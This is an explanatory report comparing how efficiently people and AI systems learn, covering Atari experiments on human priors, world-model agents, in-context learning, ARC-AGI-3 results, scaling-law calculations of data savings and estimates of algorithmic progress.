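Knowing what a key looks like helped players, but knowing that anything standing out from the background is worth visiting helped them more. The last row probably understates the effect of hiding everything, because many players gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing.

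To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similarly redrawn versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning algorithm that started with no knowledge. Hiding the objects, their meaning or the solid surfaces made no significant difference to its performance. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attributed this to weight sharing in its network, which in effect builds in the assumption that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

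Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of the human advantage. Forty people finished a small game in about 3,000 key inputs, and another forty needed about 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. The algorithm needed about 4 million inputs for either version, so people were about 1,300 times as fast with the familiar pictures and 600 times as fast without them. If hiding every visual cue slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, they would still be about 120 times as fast. But these players would still know that things fall, that arrow keys move the character and that games have goals. The algorithm was also weak by today's standards.

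Priors can also mislead people. In a game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by giving a machine some human assumptions. Their program, which was not a neural network, started out assuming that the world contains objects, that objects follow physical rules, and that some objects are agents with goals. It had to learn each game's specific rules. It proposed rules to explain what it had observed, explored objects whose behaviour it couldn't yet predict, and planned by simulating the game under its current rules. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, within minutes of play.

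So known methods can learn at human speed once they have suitable priors. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, which have to learn those priors from data. The researchers had also chosen assumptions that suit this type of game.

### Practice inside a world model

A network with no such priors can still get by with less experience if it learns a world model. Suppose a game character has fallen into a pit a few times. A model-free learner, which changes its behaviour only in response to real outcomes, may have to fall in many more times before it reliably jumps. A learner with a world model can use the same few falls to predict what happens at the edge of a pit, then practise jumping inside the model.

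EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets 100,000 moves in each game, or about two hours of play. It repeats four steps:

1. A network turns the screen into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward for any action.
2. Before each move, the system picks a few possible actions and simulates where they lead, with more simulations for the promising ones. With four candidates and 16 simulations, it could try each candidate twice, drop the worst two and try the others four more times each.
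3. It trains the part of the network that suggests moves to favour the actions that did best in simulation.
4. It goes back to stored moves and searches again with its improved world model, so the same real experience teaches it more.

With those numbers, 100,000 real moves would come with 1.6 million simulations, even before the system returned to any old ones.

Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester with about two hours of practice gets 1. Across 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but it beat the tester on only 15. A few huge wins raise the mean, such as Asterix, where it scored 62,000 points to the tester's 8,500. It did best in fast arcade games with frequent rewards and worst in games where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any. On Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it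 scored 100 points and the tester about 70,000. A person already knows that a detective should look for clues, which a network that starts from random numbers has to learn.

Playing time is roughly equal in this comparison, but the person has the advantage in prior knowledge, and the machine in reaction speed and computation. Researchers have also spent years tuning algorithms on these games. Even so, a network with no prior knowledge did better than a person on more than half of them, which suggests that a machine's learning procedure can be efficient when rewards are frequent.

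Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, has a larger world model and doesn't interact with the real game while it is learning. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised by trial and error inside the simulation. It was the first system to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row. Earlier methods that imitated human players used 100 times as much data and did worse. Dreamer 4 learned to predict the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard actions as when all of them did.

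The Dreamer 4 study tested how far practice in simulation can replace real practice in Minecraft, but it didn't have people learn from the same recordings. Those recordings add up to about five months of waking life. A beginner needs far less time to find a diamond, but already knows what trees, stone and pickaxes are.

Byrnes objects to counting only a system's real experience. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as important for understanding the system. A person who rehearses a chess game mentally isn't paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience, whereas a computer can simulate thousands of games at once. Byrnes accepts that simulated practice is valuable to a developer with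 plenty of computing power and little data, but he argues that it doesn't make the machine's learning procedure as good as the brain's.

### Learning in the parameters and learning in the prompt

A developer can teach a language model something new by fine-tuning it, which changes its parameters, or by putting the material in the prompt, which relies on in-context learning. Han and McClelland compared both methods with human learning on the same material in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025).

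One experiment used made-up rankings of five famous Americans by chess ability, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", each followed by the correct answer. People went through the statements 20 times. During training, the two names in each pair always appeared in the same order. The test afterwards also included pairs in the opposite order, and pairs that had never appeared together, which a learner could answer only by combining several facts.

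| | People | Fine-tuned models | Models with the statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to exceed 90% accuracy | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Test accuracy when Einstein ranked above Presley | 90% | 79% | Better than fine-tuned, worse than people |
| Test accuracy when Presley ranked above Einstein | 86% | 73% | Better than fine-tuned, worse than people |

The fine-tuned models learned the eight statements perfectly, but did no better than chance when the names came in the opposite order. The comparison with people is inexact because the human results include only the 54 out of 72 people who learned the statements well enough to pass a threshold, and because the speed of fine-tuning depends partly on settings the researchers chose. The three models had at most 70 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's, so the measured gap between people and in-context learning is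 probably out of date.

The difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning has a more lasting cause. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters to make the right answer more probable after a particular sentence, but those changes need not affect what the network does when the same two names appear in the opposite order. With in-context learning, the original statements are still in the prompt when the model processes the question. A mechanism called attention compares each word of the question with all the earlier text and draws on the most relevant parts. This lets the model combine two statements when it needs them, an ability it acquired in pretraining.

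In-context learning doesn't last because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. What the model learns exists only as temporary activity computed from the prompt, so it is lost when a new session begins without that text. A developer can save the text and supply it again, but the prompt has limited room and the model must reprocess the text each time. Putting the knowledge into the parameters requires more training, which has the weaknesses that Han and McClelland found.

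People can remember the material after it is gone, and many also reorganise it. More than half of the successful participants reported turning the separate statements into a single ranked list while learning, without being told to. People who used such a list during the test were faster than the others and about 10 percentage points more accurate. When Han and McClelland put a ready-made list in the prompt of one of the models, it answered almost perfectly. The model could reason from a good summary of the facts but had not produced one on its own. Han and McClelland suggest that a better model of human learning would combine in-context learning with a separate memory that can store, retrieve and revise what it has learned.

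### Unfamiliar puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed 40 million practice games and the other a thousand. By Chollet's definition the second is more intelligent, unless its designers built in a lot of chess knowledge. Skill alone doesn't show which program is more intelligent, because developers can raise a program's skill with more practice or more built-in knowledge.

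To measure efficiency, Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 competition on a harder second version scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% the year before. These scores may partly reflect practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, found that a Gemini 3 model correctly used the puzzles' numerical colour codes, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

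*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, a set of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents, much like the ones Tsividis and colleagues built into their program.

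The score compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

Level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating the baseline is capped. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, a typical person would score below 100%. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

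Models improved extremely fast in 2026:

| Model | When reported | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November (100%) and December (70.3%) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

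GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. The two columns differ in the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

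Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had different set-ups. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none" when it had the better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in Sol.

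The standard set-up is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the version with memory seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person's thoughts don't disappear after every move. Memory is also a general method of keeping context, while software that researchers write for particular games can be much less general. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

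With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By Chollet's measure, a machine now learns games of this kind faster than people do.

Astra did this partly by building world models. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Models from earlier in the year often failed at this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that correctly noticed what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule, or mistook a new game for one they knew from training. Sometimes they completed a level without learning how the game worked, and then failed the next.

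Explicit world models also help weaker systems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. Those games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran the games it did badly on and kept the better score. *Tycho* (2026) reports a smaller gain in efficiency from a similar method. On the 157 levels that an agent completed both with and without programmed world models, it used 19% fewer actions with them (7,187 compared with 8,857).

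ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not thinking, so it measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $20 a game. The games are also small and predictable, with a clear end to every level. ARC Prize says that mastering them isn't proof of general intelligence, and it is planning a fourth version that requires inventing new ideas.

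### How much of human speed is prior knowledge?

For a short, self-contained task, prior knowledge probably accounts for most of the human advantage over a network that starts from nothing. People take more than ten times as long without familiar visual cues. A program with hand-built assumptions learns about as fast as people, and a pretrained network with a good memory can learn faster. The advantage can't be divided exactly between prior knowledge and the learning procedure, because each makes the other more useful. For example, EfficientZero V2's efficient procedure didn't help it much in the game Private Eye, where it lacked prior knowledge of what to look for.

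The learning procedure seems to matter more when the learning has to last. Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people and couldn't use what they had learned in reverse. A lack of background knowledge doesn't explain that failure, because the models had already learned who Einstein and Presley were.

Byrnes attributes the gap mainly to a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that researchers haven't yet discovered, rather than to priors. His comparison with a teenage driver already includes the teenager's earlier life, and he says no known general algorithm could learn as well from the same experience.

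ARC-AGI-3 weakens this argument, because Astra is a general model that got broad training and then learned unfamiliar games quickly. But the comparison doesn't meet Byrnes's condition that both learners have the same amount of data, since leading models train on vastly more text than anyone could read. Prior knowledge can explain why an adult learns a new game in minutes, but not how the adult acquired that knowledge from so little experience. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group similar things by three to five months, and these are the two kinds of prior knowledge that helped their players most. Either evolution supplies much of this knowledge or infants learn it very efficiently.

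Researchers could separate those possibilities by training a network on only what a child experiences and then testing it on unfamiliar games, but nobody appears to have done this. Faisal reports that a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the second version of Chollet's puzzles. A system can evidently solve some of them without training on internet data, but a child can use the same knowledge to solve the puzzles and to learn a board game or a new word.

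## Can larger models or more computation make up for less data?

People may need less data than machines simply because their brains have more connections. If so, developers can close the gap by building larger models, without first discovering a better learning algorithm.

An essay on the forum LessWrong makes this case, and Byrnes replied to it in the comments. The essay compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, which would make the brain about 15 times as large. Like Hinton, the essay's author describes the brain as having many connections but little experience, while developers train smaller networks on far more data.

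The author's best example is the self-driving car. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using its driving software, which is many human lifetimes of practice. But the network has to fit in the car's 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the driver's brain has over 4,000 times as many connections as the network has parameters. The author gives a 60% chance that a scaled-up version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This is hard to test because the network would need over a thousand times as much memory as the car has.

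### Patel's calculation

Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that size can't explain the gap. He claims that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. He gives no working, but we can reconstruct it from the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss is E + A/N^a + B/D^b for N parameters and D tokens:

1. A compute-optimal model divides its training computation between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Computation is proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size penalty, A/N^a, by about a%, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty, B/D^b, by about b%. At the best division these changes cancel, so the size penalty equals b/a times the data penalty.
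2. Together, the two penalties come to 1 + b/a times the data penalty.
3. Infinitely many parameters would remove the size penalty. The data penalty could then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returned to its old level.
4. Dividing the data by k multiplies the data penalty by k^b. The largest possible saving is therefore the k for which k^b equals 1 + b/a:

k = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, imply an approximately 8.5-fold saving in data. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply a saving of about 7.1-fold. Patel's figure is slightly high, but he is right that different constants would hardly matter. *E*, *A* and *B* do not affect the result, and with *a* at 0.34, no value of *b* could raise the saving above 19-fold. A thousandfold saving would require *a* to be less than half its fitted value.

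Training with slightly less data requires little extra computation, but larger reductions require an extremely large amount. The table uses the corrected formula to estimate what it would take to match Chinchilla's loss with less data.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training computation (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
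| 350 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 |
| 233 billion | 18 trillion | 42 |
| 211 billion | 100 trillion | 215 |
| 188 billion | Infinite | Infinite |

The saving in the last row is slightly more than 7.1 times because Chinchilla was a little too small for its data. A model 15 times larger, the brain's supposed size advantage over Claude Mythos, would need about a quarter of the data. A model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would already be close to the limit.

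Size appears to help even less if we start from the 200 million tokens that Patel thinks a person gets. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large network trained on those tokens would predict text only as well as a compute-optimal model with 55 million parameters. That is less than half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Where the calculation could mislead

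Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, but developers overtrain many of their smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its small size accounts for most of its avoidable loss. An infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens, which is nearly 170 times fewer but still 450 times what a person gets. Size can therefore explain much more of the gap for small models, including any that have to fit in a car.

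The Chinchilla formula may also fail at the scale of a brain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized model with 100 trillion would have about 6,000 times as many. If size and data interact, as in *Skaling*, and very large networks learn more from each token than the formula implies, they could save more data than it predicts.

A more basic problem is that lower prediction error isn't the same as greater skill. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022, according to the LessWrong essay. A person might never match Chinchilla's loss, however much they read, yet people can do many things that Chinchilla can't. Patel's tenfold saving is in the data needed to reach a given loss, while his gap of "thousands to millions" is in the data needed to reach a given level of skill, so we can't simply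 divide one by the other.

Finally, the calculation assumes that developers keep the same training method. Researchers can test this assumption by holding the amount of data fixed and measuring how much a model improves with more computation.

### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to spend more computation is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found almost no difference between a model trained on 400 billion different tokens and one trained on 200 billion twice. Repetition can therefore reduce the data needed to as little as a quarter, and it takes no more computation than training on the same amount of new text.

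Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, which matches Patel's estimate for a person. With ordinary training, bigger models eventually did worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, probably because it overfitted, learning accidental details of its training text that didn't help with new text. With so little data, the Chinchilla formula overestimates how much size alone can help.

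Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for ordinary training. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of the floor, so even an infinitely large model would have done little better.

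Training several networks and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, worked better than enlarging one network. This may be because networks with different random starting points pick up different patterns in the same text. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as ordinary training would have done with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many infinitely large networks would raise this to 5.17 times. These savings are in addition to any from repeating the text and choosing the best model size, since the ordinary method already did both. They persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

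The team got a much larger saving when it gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single copy trained with the published settings on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, so the researchers report a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of this saving came from better settings, as updating the parameters after smaller batches of text alone raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

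The Slowrun challenge, a contest that began in 2026, takes this approach further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a method for a network with 1.8 billion parameters:

1. The network goes through the text repeatedly. Every two passes, its learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, starts high and falls to a low value.
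2. The system saves a copy of the network each time the rate reaches its lowest point. The high rate at the start of the next cycle then pushes the network towards a different solution.
3. After the first few cycles, the network also learns from the previous copy by distillation.
4. A small set of text that no copy has trained on determines how much weight each copy gets in the final prediction.

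With 256 passes in total, this method matched what the contest's baseline would achieve with about 12 times as much data, compared with 10 times for a strong ordinary ensemble. With 960 passes, the figure rose to 12.9 times, or 16 times on benchmark questions. The models were still weak, and the best scored only 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Those last passes nearly quadrupled the training but raised the saving only from 12 to 12.9. In total, the networks read 96 billion tokens to get the benefit of 1.29 billion different ones, or about 74 read for each.

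### Making more data

Another option is to have a model write new training text. Yang and colleagues first find pairs of related documents in the original collection, such as a scientific paper and a computer program based on it. They train a model to write the second document from the first. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on both the original and generated text. No stronger model supplies extra knowledge, so any improvement comes from using the original documents better.

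In the first test, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens in total, but had only 10 billion tokens of real text. Adding invented documents raised its average score on factual and common-sense questions by 2.3 percentage points compared with repeating the real text. Having 20 times as much real text raised it by 5.5 points, so adding invented documents achieved 42% of that gain. In a larger test with 50 billion tokens of real text, the figure was 48%, though the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text. The LessWrong essay gives a figure of roughly 60% for the best result, which may come from a larger model.

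If test scores rise with the logarithm of the data, as Yang and colleagues suggest, the method helped about as much as having 3.5 times as much text in the first test and 3 times as much in the second. The models being compared read the same number of tokens, but this leaves out the extra computation used to match documents, train the model that wrote the new text, and generate that text. About 15% of the invented documents in the first test and 9% in the second contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents.

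Lee and colleagues tried training a network on non-language data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which every cell repeatedly changes according to the same rule about its neighbours. Each example followed a different rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The essay reports that training on 160 million tokens of these patterns, followed by ordinary training on text, gave up to about 6% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss). Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. This looked like a way to replace, with little computation, the prior that evolution gives people.

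Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a 5.4% improvement from synthetic patterns. The advantage disappeared when they chose smaller random starting values for the numbers that represent each token, which improved both methods but helped ordinary training more. With equal computation, in tests of up to 50 billion tokens, synthetic patterns never gave a lower loss than real text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, rereading them worked better than using synthetic patterns.

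Extra training on the patterns did help when added to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which is close to the amount a child receives, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. An artificial prior may therefore help a learner with very little data, but more text soon provides the same benefit.

### How much of the gap this closes

| Method | Saving in data | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model, same training method | 7 to 8.5 times (calculated) | None |
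| Repeating text | Up to 4 times | 400 billion tokens read, in two passes |
| Larger model with stronger weight decay | 2.1 times | 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens |
| Ensemble as well | 3.75 times | Five such models, 200 million tokens |
| Ensemble with extra training in mathematics | 17.5 times | Eight models of 3 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens |
| Slowrun method | 12.9 times on loss, 16 on benchmarks | 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens |
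| Invented documents | 3 to 3.5 times (estimated) | 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens |
| Cellular automata before text | None at equal computation | 881 million parameters, 50 billion tokens |

These savings have different baselines and partly overlap, so multiplying them would be wrong. But even multiplying the 7.1 times for infinite model size, 12.9 for Slowrun and 3.5 for invented documents gives only about 320 times, while the smallest estimate of the gap in total language is 50,000 times.

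However, the gap in ordinary grammar may be as small as 12-fold, and a tenfold saving in data could close most of it if the saving applies to grammar as well as to loss. The BabyLM contest can't test whether it does, because it limits models to ten passes over their text, while the best Slowrun results used hundreds of passes.

### Bought with computation or gained for free

Most of the large savings in data require a lot of computation. The essay predicts that this trade-off will become more common, because developers will use up the improvements that save both data and computation. Its example of such an improvement was training on cellular automata, but Stern and colleagues' results have since undermined that example.

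Some ways of learning from less data need little or no extra computation. Stronger weight decay and smaller batches, for example, add almost no arithmetic. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analyses a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, with model size and text source held constant. He estimates that the computation required has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. Because model size is fixed, most of that reduction must come from training on fewer tokens, so the models use less data as well as less computation. Gundlach warns that some of the techniques may work only on small models or in this contest.

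When AI is compared with people, Byrnes objects to repeating data for the same reason he objects to simulated practice. At Patel's rate, a person would need about 8,600 years to go through 100 million tokens 960 times.

For forecasting, the amount of computation needed to make up for less data may matter more than whether models learn as people do. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. At that rate, developers could use 74 times as much computation in about three years. They would then have good reason to use more computation to make up for limited data, and sample efficiency would improve because of scale, without a new learning rule. A forecaster who treats efficiency and scale as competing predictors could count the same progress as evidence for either one.

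Some new companies are betting that they can train AI with less data and less computation. One is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026, although it has no product yet. Flourish was reportedly raising about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Investors evidently think large improvements are possible, but these companies don't have to match human learning to make money. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, said that getting even 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable".

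## How fast is AI's learning efficiency improving, and why?

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling for more than a decade, probably severalfold each year, though the exact rate is very uncertain. Researchers disagree about whether the gains come from better learning methods, better data, or larger training runs that get more out of a few old inventions. If better learning methods explain little of the fall, AI systems may need much less computation to train even though their ability to learn has improved little.

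### Two ways to estimate software progress

Estimating software progress requires each model's release date, its training computation, and some measure of its ability. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and then look for later models that reached it with less computation than any before them. On a chart of training computation against release date, these models form a falling line whose slope is the rate of software progress.

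Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with benchmark scores for models from 2023 to 2025, and fitted a line for each level of ability to show how the computation needed to reach it changed over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average that he weighted by judgment fell about 60-fold.

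These lines are noisy because each passes through only a handful of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also tried the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and their lines fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year. As an example of how the method can go wrong, they note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a fall of about 244 million-fold in a year.

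The other method is to fit one equation to all the models at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and assumes that every parameter and every token became more useful by a constant percentage each year. The computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Even so, growth in computation contributed more to the models' improvement than better software did.

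The 2025 team used a simpler equation. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for 179 models, then assumed that:

ability = k × ln(training computation) + s

Here k is how much ability rises with computation, and s is the quality of the software. To find k, the team compared small and large models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because these share methods and data. k averaged 0.168 across three families. Among the most capable models, s rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better software therefore raised ability as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

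The result depends heavily on k. With the value from the Llama 2 family alone, software progress is about 4-fold a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it is about 20-fold. When k is small, extra computation does little for ability, so software must account for more of the improvement.

### The estimates

Researchers can also train old and new designs side by side instead of relying on the record of past models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared learning methods this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and Patel and Han compared both methods and data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). The table includes their results and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that Epoch AI lists. It also includes a best guess that Anson Ho, who led both of the studies above, published with Epoch in February 2026.

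| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in computation | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated by Epoch) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation, with k from three model families | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| The same team | Equation fitted to all models together | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
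| The same team | Lines through models of equal ability | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 (across lines) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Lines and earlier studies, forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Equation, mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment, all training included | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | Small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | See below |
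| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The experiments give the lowest figures, partly because they leave out many improvements and use very small models. Their narrow range in the last row covers only measurement noise. Epoch AI gets a middling estimate, that software improved 2- to 5-fold a year, from a simple comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models took about the same amount of training computation, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. "Several-fold a year" is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but no single figure is very reliable.

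All the estimates also mostly describe pretraining, because developers publish little about how much computation they spend on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how quickly post-training is becoming more efficient, although it has driven much of the recent improvement. Early reasoning models learned in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this raised their scores on some mathematics and science tests as much as ten times the pretraining computation would have. Anthropic has suggested that post-training improves threefold a year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

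The missing data can also distort the other figures. If part of a model's ability comes from post-training that nobody counted, its training will look more efficient than it was.

### A bias that could run either way

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that it matters because developers choose how much data and computation to use partly based on how good their methods are.

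Suppose one developer has much better methods than its rival. It can release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to gather more. The rival trains on ten times as much data and only matches it. If researchers fit an equation that ignores the difference in methods, the extra data will look useless. They will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better software.

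The equation can also underestimate software progress. If the developers with the best methods also gather the most data, gains from their methods will be counted as gains from data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when developers with better methods had less data, and 16.5% when they had more. He warns that the sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

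He has some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too fast. In controlled experiments, where methods stay fixed and only the amount of data changes, the exponent on data in the scaling law is about 0.37. Fitting the equation to historical models gave about 0.04. Software progress is calculated by dividing a growth rate by this exponent, so using 0.37 would make the estimated progress about nine times slower.

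The factor of nine divides the logarithm of the yearly gain, not the gain itself. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and a ninth of that is 0.12, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data, but Anson Ho has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

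This problem affects his 2025 equation less because the equation measures the effect of computation within families of models that share methods and data. But k comes from only three families with four models each. Whitfill would prefer to solve the problem with experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, decides how much computation to use with each method.

### Testing the inventions one by one

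Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, gives another reason to want experiments. The two models have fairly similar designs, but if software had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how the known design changes could add up to that.

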